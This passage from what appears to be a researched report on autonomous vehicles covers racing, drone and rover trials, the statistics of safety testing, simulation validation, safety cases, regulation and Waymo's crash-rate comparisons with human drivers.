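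Size is an obstacle too. They deliberately kept their networks small, at between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. Alpamayo 1, the driving model that Nvidia has released to researchers, is far larger, with 10 billion parameters, although neurons and parameters are different units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network.

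For a full driving network, engineers would also have to define mathematically the property they want to prove. To prove that the car never hits a pedestrian, for example, they would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian. The proof would also have to cover many seconds of driving, in which each command changes the next image and other road users react. Guan and colleagues describe formal verification of such networks as much less developed than benchmark testing and expect practical systems to need run-time checks.

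Verification may become useful for the filters sooner than for the planners. The networks that Dallas and colleagues trained to approximate V have two or three layers of 512 neurons, which makes them much smaller than the smallest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified. A proof for such a network could rule out errors in the learned approximation, but it would still depend on the assumed friction.

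## What have race cars, aircraft, drones and rovers shown?

Some of the hardest field trials of planning and control have taken place on racetracks, in military airspace and on Mars, where engineers can push a vehicle to its physical limits, or let it steer itself for hours, with little risk to bystanders. Both optimisation-based and learned controllers have worked well in these trials. The race cars' worst failures came when another car did something unexpected.

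### Race cars on ovals

Full-size driverless racing became a regular competition with the Indy Autonomous Challenge in the United States. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), by the team from the Technical University of Munich, describes nine university teams that wrote their own software for identical cars based on Indy Lights single-seaters. Each car drove alone in the competition at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway, while the one at the Las Vegas Motor Speedway required cars to pass each other.

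The cars raced at 150 mph (240 km/h) or more, but the MIT-Pitt-RW team judged in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) that the series was still far from challenging human racing drivers.

### Munich's winning car of 2024

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) took driverless racing to Formula 1 circuits, which combine hard braking with sharp bends in both directions. The organisers supply identical cars and the teams write the software. At the first event, in April 2024, eight teams competed at the Yas Marina Circuit. Every session began on cold tyres, which grip poorly. The rules barred teams from intervening during official sessions.

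*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) describes the software that won the event for Munich. Its planner generates many four-second candidate trajectories. It discards any that turn too tightly, leave the track, break race control's speed limit or clearly need more grip than is available, then picks the remaining one with the lowest cost. A tube MPC controller follows that trajectory. A neural network detects other cars in lidar data, while planning, prediction and control use conventional methods.

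Friction is hard to measure in advance, so the team found the car's limits one corner at a time. Their *grip map* divides the track into cells and gives each cell a multiplier for the acceleration the planner may use. Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements showing that grip often varies by 50% around a circuit. The team raised the limits gradually over two months of testing, starting in slow corners and those with plenty of run-off. They also modelled how grip changed as the tyres warmed up.

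The car had three levels of emergency response. In a *safe stop*, it slowed down while still replanning its path. In an *emergency stop*, it followed the last safe emergency trajectory and halted as fast as it could. If autonomous driving was no longer safe, it applied all the brakes and straightened the steering. Anti-lock brakes and traction control limited the consequences when the planned trajectory required too much grip.

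On its fastest lap, the car reached about 70 m/s (250 km/h) and accelerations of around 2 g, and stayed within a metre of its planned path at all but one corner. The lap took 118.985 seconds, less than 10% longer than former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat's. In the four-car final, the Munich team started third and won.

The car collided with its opponent in an earlier round. It had predicted that the opponent would head for the inside of a bend and had planned to follow through the next two turns, but the opponent braked sooner than predicted.

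### Unimore's faster lap of 2025

*Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* describes the car of Unimore, the team from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. The car uses model predictive control (MPC) for both planning and control, with the same vehicle model. The planner looks six seconds ahead and updates 20 times a second. The controller looks 2.6 seconds ahead and updates 100 times a second. On average, the planner takes 15 milliseconds per update and the controller takes 5, well within the 50 and 10 milliseconds available.

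The planner normally continues from its previous plan instead of from the car's measured position. If it restarted from the measured position each time, it would keep erasing the error that the controller is supposed to correct. It restarts from the car's real state only when the error becomes too large or the objective changes.

Unimore switches between several sets of cost weights depending on the situation. When the rear tyres start to slide, for example, the controller gives less weight to staying on the line and more to stability. In one real slide, the car entered the first corner slightly too fast. After the switch, the planned steering correction grew from about 1° to 6°. The car reached an angle of about 13° to its direction of travel and was stable again roughly 20 m later.

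On its fastest lap, the car mostly stayed within 40 cm of its planned path. The largest error, about 60 cm, occurred where a bump briefly increased the load on the tyres. The controller's model did not account for this effect or for the turbocharger's lag, which caused a speed error out of the first turn.

The paper documents one fast lap, one recovery from a slide and two overtakes during the final, so it shows what the controller can do but not how often it fails. Stability control software also helps keep such cars on the track. In simulations for *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026), the car without it had the lowest usable acceleration limit. The researchers also tested the system on a real A2RL car during the 2025 season.

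Learned driving plays a smaller part in these results. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents a racing agent based on a world model. Its developers built that model using runs of a real A2RL car and did part of their validation in simulation. Munich's and Unimore's lap times are evidence for conventional planning and optimisation-based control.

### How close are the cars to human drivers?

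| Track and year | Autonomous lap | Human driver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yas Marina, 2024 | 118.985 s (Munich) | Kvyat | Under 10% |
| Yas Marina, short layout, 2025 | 59.13 s (Munich) | Kvyat, 57.57 s | 2.7% |
| Yas Marina, short layout, 2025 | 58.76 s (Unimore) | Kvyat, 57.57 s | 2.1% |
| Imola, testing in 2026 | Time not published | Juju Noda | 0.85 s, or about 0.9% |

TUM (2025) described its car's performance in November 2025 as on a par with a professional racing driver's for the first time. That is generous, since a gap of 1.6 seconds a lap would add up to more than half a lap over the 20-lap final. TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* quotes the team leader, Simon Sagmeister, as saying that the car has yet to match peak human performance. Unimore's comparison is unusually well matched because Kvyat drove the same car with the same settings and track conditions.

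The lap-time gap between autonomous cars and a professional driver fell from about 10 seconds in 2024 to 1.58 seconds in 2025, according to the league's figures in NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). Laps took about twice as long in 2024, so as a share of lap time the gap shrank by only a factor of three or four. The Imola result is harder to interpret because Noda is a different driver and the league compared her benchmark with the best lap from several days of testing.

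### Crashes and retirements

A fast lap on an empty track is little evidence of how a car will race in traffic. Six cars started the final in November 2025 (Autosport, 2025). Unimore's car hit the back of a slower one and went into the barriers, which put both out of the race (evo India), and Munich won.

Awan (2026), in *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola*, describes a worse outcome on 5 September 2026. Five cars entered the 12-lap race after nine days of testing at the circuit, some of it in rain and hail. Munich's car had a technical problem on the formation lap and returned to the pits. Unimore was leading when its car also had a technical problem and stopped. PoliMOVE, Politecnico di Milano's team, was less than a second behind and ran into it.

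That left two cars. Kinetiz, a team from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, won after starting fourth. The runner-up had started last, according to its own university, Constructor University (2026). The three fastest qualifiers had all dropped out.

So at least five of the 11 cars entered in these two races did not finish. This count excludes another race that the league planned for October 2026 in Abu Dhabi.

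In each of the three collisions, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the car behind had not allowed for how slow the car ahead was and ran into it. None of the accounts gives poor path tracking as a cause. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the 2024 crash to a wrong prediction, but it is unclear from the published accounts of the other two whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

### Racing drones

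Autonomous racing drones were much slower than human pilots in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the best one, from the MAVLab group at Delft University of Technology, took 11 seconds to complete a course that a professional flew in six. It had also crashed out of the season's first race.

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, closed that gap. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced it against three human champions through a seven-gate course. They trained its policy in simulation, then recorded real flights and measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these differences to the simulator as a residual correction and continued training. In the races, Swift relied on its own camera and motion sensors.

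Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. The researchers had not trained it to recover after a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do. Its vision also depended on the surroundings looking much as they had during data collection, so a change in lighting could have made it fail.

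A2RL then tested whether other teams could do the same in open competition. In 2025, 14 teams reached the finals. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot* reports that MAVLab's drone flew two laps of a 170 m course in 17 seconds, averaging about 20 m/s, and beat three champion pilots head to head. ESA (2025) traces the drone's AI to work done a few years earlier in the European Space Agency's Advanced Concepts Team.

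The 2026 championship limited each autonomous drone to one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, without satellite positioning or lidar (DroneDJ, 2026). TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.03 seconds (DroneLife, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*, 2026). Its drone then met the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim in a best-of-nine final. Dajani describes a close contest that Kim won after the drone made a mistake (*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

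The pilots and the leading teams were different in 2025 and 2026, so the results don't show that autonomous drones got worse. The best drones and the best human pilots are close enough for either to win, and one error can decide a series.

### A fighter jet and a fleet of balloons

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test machine-learning agents in close-range air combat. Safety pilots on board could take control at any moment. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the agents improved during the trial.

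In September 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 and came within about 600 m of it. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but did not say who won. The trial is good evidence that a learned agent can fly a real jet within agreed safety rules for the length of a test. The 21 test flights are far too few to measure a crash rate, and the software kept changing between them.

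Loon, an Alphabet company, provided the strongest comparison between a learned controller and a conventional one. Its balloons carried internet equipment about 20 km up and had to stay roughly above a fixed point on the ground. They had no engines to push them sideways, so they steered by rising or sinking to find wind blowing in a useful direction. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) describe the learned controller in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*. They trained it in simulation on historical winds with random variations, a form of domain randomisation.

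Over 39 days above the Pacific, balloons using the learned policy stayed within 50 km of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for balloons using Loon's existing controller. The balloons with the learned policy also used less power to change altitude. Because both groups flew in the same region over the same period, the difference is much easier to attribute to the controller than the traffic results from Nashville are. A failure usually meant that a balloon drifted away and had to wait for a better wind.

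### Driving on Mars

A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so operators cannot steer a rover in real time. NASA's Perseverance finds its own way round rocks. It builds a height map of the ground from stereo images, compares possible paths and rejects any where a deliberately pessimistic estimate shows that the rover might tilt too far or scrape its underside. The method uses geometry rather than a learned policy.

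Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that the rover's autonomous navigation system evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km it drove in its first Martian year. The rover drove up to about 700 m without a human reviewing the route. It moves at no more than about 4 cm/s, so it has time to compute a path and can stop almost instantly if it finds no safe one.

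In December 2025, NASA let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, do part of the route planning that human drivers normally do for the Perseverance rover. Claude used images and slope data from orbit to place waypoints for the rover to follow. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance then drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, as NASA reported in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

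Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to establish a failure rate. Engineers also checked the AI's plans, so the drives don't show how the route would have turned out without that check.

### What made these trials workable

| Vehicle | Knowledge of the course | Other moving agents | Likely cost of a failure | Human backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2RL cars | Detailed map and days or weeks of practice | Up to five race cars | A damaged car | Race control can slow or stop cars |
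| Racing drones | Gates known in advance | Few or none | A broken drone | Little during a race |
| X-62A | Open test airspace | One aircraft | Lives and an aircraft | Safety pilots aboard |
| Loon balloons | Uncertain wind forecasts | None nearby | Time away from the target | Staff on the ground |
| Perseverance | Orbital images and its own cameras | None | An irreplaceable rover | Engineers check plans beforehand |

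Each trial left out part of the problem that a car faces in a city. The racing teams could rehearse every corner. Loon flew in uncertain winds but had almost nothing to hit. Perseverance drove over ground that nobody had seen up close, and losing it would have been a disaster, but it moved slowly and could stop safely almost anywhere. The X-62A could not stop in mid-air, so it carried people who could take over.

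### Which results carry over to public roads?

The racing results show that MPC, an optimisation-based method, can run fast enough to control a full-size car at 250 km/h and keep it within about half a metre of its path near the limit of grip. Ordinary driving needs far less grip, so following a good path on a dry road should be easier.

The racing teams' knowledge of grip transfers less well to road cars. Munich's team learned it by driving the same corners repeatedly, but a road car may meet ice on a bend it has never driven before. Unimore's recovery from a slide is more relevant, because stability control has to work after the estimate of grip has proved wrong.

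Swift and Loon show that policies trained in simulation can outperform strong alternatives on real vehicles. Swift did so on a course its developers had prepared for, after training in a simulator fitted to that particular drone with data from a few flights. A road car's simulator would also have to reproduce the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, which a few recorded journeys can't capture. Loon's experimental design is easier to apply to road cars than its policy. A company could assign two versions of a planner to similar cars in the same city during the same weeks, then compare how they drive.

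Perseverance's safeguards depend on engineers having hours to check a drive on Mars, whereas a car in traffic has to act at once. Staff could also check a delivery robot's route in advance, but not how it would respond to a child who runs in front of it.

The race cars' crash record does not show how often road cars would crash. Two of the five cars at Imola collided, but the five covered at most about 300 km between them in the race, which is too short a distance to estimate a crash rate. Racing also involves risks, such as overtaking at 250 km/h, that a path planner for road cars would be designed to avoid.

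A more serious limit is how the cars predicted one another's movements. Munich's software assumed that every rival would aim for the fastest lap and follow the league's right-of-way rules. Its predictions were good, but its car still crashed when a rival braked early. On a city street, the people around a car have different destinations, and some don't know the rules or ignore them.

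## How much testing is enough before deployment?

A few hundred kilometres of racing can't establish a crash rate, and most road-testing programmes can't establish a death rate. Deaths are so rare in ordinary driving that a car could cover 50 million miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average human driver. Developers therefore add other evidence, much of it from simulations, whose value depends on how well they predict real driving.

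### The rule of three

Suppose the chance of a death is p in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If nothing has happened in n miles, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

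NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than that, its developer would need about 272 million miles without a death. This requirement grows as human drivers get safer. It would be 252 million miles at the 2024 rate of 1.19, and 303 million at 0.99, the early estimate for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

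*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) popularised the argument that test driving alone can't practically show that autonomous cars are safe before they are deployed. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their own rate was no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, which took over Google's project, has since passed 200 million, but only by putting driverless cars into service first.

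The test would also often fail safe cars. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would cause three deaths in 272 million miles on average, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none, which it must do to pass. Even a car ten times safer would fail about one time in four.

### After a death, or a software update

One death doesn't end the test, but it raises the mileage needed to show that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. These are the totals at the 2025 rate, again with 95% confidence:

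| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |
| 10 | 1.54 billion |

Showing that the car is *safer* takes much longer. If H is the human death rate and λ the car's, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the required miles is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ)]²

The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Showing that a car is 5% safer would take 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference H − λ, which is smaller in this case.

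These calculations assume that the car never changes, but developers keep updating the software. An update that improves merging might also make the car slower to react to cyclists, so the old version's miles don't automatically count for the new one. A company that released an update every three months and restarted its mileage count each time would have to drive 3 million miles a day to reach 272 million before the next release.

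A researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that engineers already have some confidence in a car before testing it, and that test driving should be judged by how much it adds to that confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think that otherwise it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be nearly 99% sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 89%. An earlier version's record can provide some of the starting confidence, if engineers can justify how much of it still applies after the update. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

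### Smaller crashes and rebuilt ones

Less severe events provide data much sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a developer could show that its vehicles match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, and the rate of reported crashes with 1.6 million crash-free miles. Showing a 20% improvement in the crash rate would still take 65 million miles.

It is difficult to estimate how often a car will kill someone from how often it has minor crashes. A car that stops abruptly might have many harmless rear-end collisions and kill nobody. Another might rarely hit anything but, once in 50 million miles, fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at high speed. The usual ratio of minor to fatal crashes comes from human drivers and may not hold for either car.

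Near misses are even more frequent. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks regulators' documents, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead was enough to tell which was the crash about 88% of the time. The recordings came from human drivers, so the study doesn't establish whether the same measure would predict crashes involving driverless cars.

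Developers can also rebuild a crash in simulation and put their software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo similarly compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, in conflicts that other road users start, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). This is a demanding comparison because many drivers in real crashes were distracted or drunk. But tests based on human drivers' crashes leave out the mistakes that only software would make.

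### Making rare events common

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent in a simulation, then corrects for their added frequency. Feng and others published a prominent version in 2023, in which the surrounding cars learned to challenge the car under test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller framework that Feng also helped develop.

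The correction is called *importance sampling*. Each simulated drive receives a weight equal to its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one normal drive in 10,000, and the test makes it happen on one in ten. Each drive with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If 1,000 test drives produce 100 cut-ins, 20 of which lead to crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or one per 50,000 normal drives. If the test simulated normal traffic instead, the developer would need 50,000 drives on average to see one crash.

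The weights are only as good as the model of normal traffic. If the model never produces a child chasing a ball, weighting cannot account for that case. Liu and colleagues also choose which vehicle should misbehave by estimating when a human driver would crash, so the test may be slow to find situations that are easy for people but hard for software.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the method to Autoware on a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. After about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware passed six of the 14 driving skills covered in a separate test. It never hit a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane (the parked-van problem), though it usually kept an excessive distance. It crashed 79% of the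 time when pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk.

The tests also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed it, so the measured crash rate is for an older version of the software. The test would have to be repeated to update that rate, but repeating 936 hours of simulation is far easier than repeating 272 million miles of driving.

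Simulated human drivers in Liu and colleagues' study crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records. This match is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to reproduce real crash patterns. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out perception failures.

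On a real track, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its supervised driving software passed all ten test cases, which used a dummy car and a dummy child. Even if those cases were a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Does simulation predict the road?

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly measured how closely simulated drives match real ones. They rebuilt recorded drives by a real car in Nvidia's simulator and ran the same driving software there. Across 138 intersection drives and 75 on curved roads, they compared the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre. Real and simulated values had a correlation above 0.9 for both measures.

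If simulated and real results are highly correlated, simulation can reduce the amount of road testing needed. This holds even if the simulator is consistently wrong, because the error can be measured from drives done both on the road and in simulation. With correlation ρ and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimated road average falls to 1 − ρ² of its value from the road drives alone, or 19% when ρ = 0.9. For one measure at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real drives.

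But the correlation between simulated and real performance depends heavily on the system. Luo and colleagues compared how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands in simulation and in reality, and found a correlation of only 0.07, which makes the simulation almost useless as a substitute for real tests. Training a network to correct the simulator's results raised the correlation to 0.62.

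The result for cars concerns averages in ordinary driving, in scenes rebuilt from past drives. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can miss rare, dangerous failures. A simulator could accurately predict the typical gap to the next car and still be wrong about how often the cars collide.

Some comparisons turn out differently on real hardware than in simulation. In the miniature-car tests by Saeed and colleagues, changing the planner increased one controller's tracking error by 60 mm in simulation but reduced it by 50 mm on the real car, though the real-world difference was within the margin of error. A developer who relied on the simulation alone might have picked the wrong planner.

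Much of the other research compares one simulation with another. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, reports that a test that needs less computation agrees closely with full closed-loop simulation. This is useful to developers, but it doesn't compare either method with real driving. The research lacks a study that forecasts a driverless fleet's crash rate from simulation and then checks the forecast against the fleet's record.

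### A safety case, claim by claim

Since no single test is enough, developers increasingly write a *safety case*, a structured argument that links claims about the car to evidence. One claim might be that the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 m ahead as it passes a parked van.

Engineers would break the claim that the car stops in time into parts they can check. Suppose the car responds within half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and slows to 33 km/h beside the van. It then travels at most 4.6 m before braking and 7.0 m while braking, so it stops in time. Engineers could check the response time in track tests with a dummy, the deceleration in brake tests, and the planner's choice of speed in simulation and driving logs.

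A reviewer then looks for ways the argument could fail. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 15 m to stop and hits the pedestrian, although every component works as designed. ISO 21448 deals with hazards like this, which come from a system's limitations rather than from faults (covered by ISO 26262). The developer could make the car pass more slowly in the wet, or exclude wet roads from its operational design domain. UL 4600 provides methods for assessing the safety case as a whole, including whether its claims cover enough; here they omit a child who runs out 6 m ahead.

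### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo described its own safety case in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The 2025 paper adds the twelve criteria that the company uses to approve a release. Six concern the driving itself:

- avoiding collisions that others initiate
- the predicted collision rate at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark
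- improper stops and stranded cars
- obeying traffic rules
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- performance in situations that could cause serious injury

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks against written requirements, software bugs, known risks and monitoring in service.

Waymo predicts its collision rate from real and simulated collisions and near-collisions, including some from earlier software releases that it considers still relevant. How much it relies on the older data depends on how much the software has changed. This is a practical way to handle updates, but it depends on the company's judgement of what each update affects.

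Specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board weighs the criteria together, giving none formal priority. It also decides how many miles the new release may drive, in which cities, and how quickly it spreads through the fleet. These limits reduce the harm if the forecast is wrong. Even if a release were ten times as deadly as the average human driver, one million miles would cause 0.11 deaths on average. Once the release is on the road, staff check whether the cars perform as predicted.

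Waymo has not published the numerical targets a release must meet, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly a release passed. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, but they and the final reviewers all work for Waymo. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a car is ready.

### What regulators require

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, pass an audit of their safety management and show that their simulations and other tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated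 driving systems*. Once a driving system is approved, its manufacturer must report serious incidents. According to a session report collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these measures than on pass-or-fail tests.

The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text is open to countries outside that system, including the United States and China.

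For approval, EU legislation (published on EUR-Lex) requires a manufacturer to pass tests and document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. China's national pilot programme, set up in 2023, requires testing and a safety assessment before Level 3 and Level 4 cars may use designated public roads.

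In the United States, NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency is updating it, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. States can require more. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the area and conditions in which a company may operate. Waymo attached one such approval, dated November 2025, to a filing with the state's utilities commission.

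Regulators are still working out how to treat learned systems. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of the UN rules for end-to-end systems because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies develop and monitor their AI instead of reapproving every model update.

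## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Once a driverless service is running, people can check the forecasts in its safety case against its crash record. Waymo's is the only large record from which outsiders can calculate a crash rate, because Waymo publishes its mileage and other companies mostly don't. On city streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, and the known weaknesses in the comparison are too small to explain the difference. There is far less evidence about deaths, freeways, snow and other companies' vehicles.

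### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with a human benchmark, the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

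| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are derived from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts, and they account for chance variation but not errors in the benchmark.

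Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault and counts injuries to people in the Waymo car, in other vehicles or on foot. Of the three most serious crashes, one happened in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco area. The count of three may be slightly low, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

The reduction varies a lot between types of crash. These are the larger groups of injury crashes:

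| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

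Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes avoided. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of those that remain, but Waymo's table doesn't show how often its car rear-ended another vehicle and how often it was rear-ended.

### How the human benchmark is built

A raw count of reported crashes would make driverless cars look far worse than they are. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 that included any contact that caused damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of each vehicle involved by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police, so Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag.

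The human crash rate starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the rate of crashed vehicles is the fair comparison. For the United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

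The benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, a national estimate used by NHTSA. It therefore divides the recorded number of injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. The true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

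The last step adjusts the human benchmark for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and eight times downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. They average 3.2 crashes per million miles, but a robotaxi that splits its miles equally between the two areas should be compared with a benchmark of 5. Waymo does this calculation with map cells of about half a square mile. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) reports that, on data to July 2024, the adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 29% and the airbag benchmark by 18%.

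These choices change the size of the reduction, but Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes. If the 29% added to the benchmark for area were also removed, the reduction would be about 66%.

The method has been peer-reviewed, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles. An earlier paper from the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, although the benchmark has changed too.

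### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, used a different benchmark for the same question in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers left the police records of human drivers' crashes unchanged and adjusted the driverless crash data instead. They read the written account of every reported driverless crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car.

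The researchers began with 1,692 records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads or under manual driving, or weren't really crashes. Of the remaining 736, the researchers judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable. They counted both groups to be cautious. Waymo's cars were driving without a human in 64 of these 159 crashes.

Waymo had those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways, had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Human drivers did a larger share of their driving in Los Angeles and a smaller share in Phoenix than Waymo did, but matching the mix of cities changes the reduction only to 67%.

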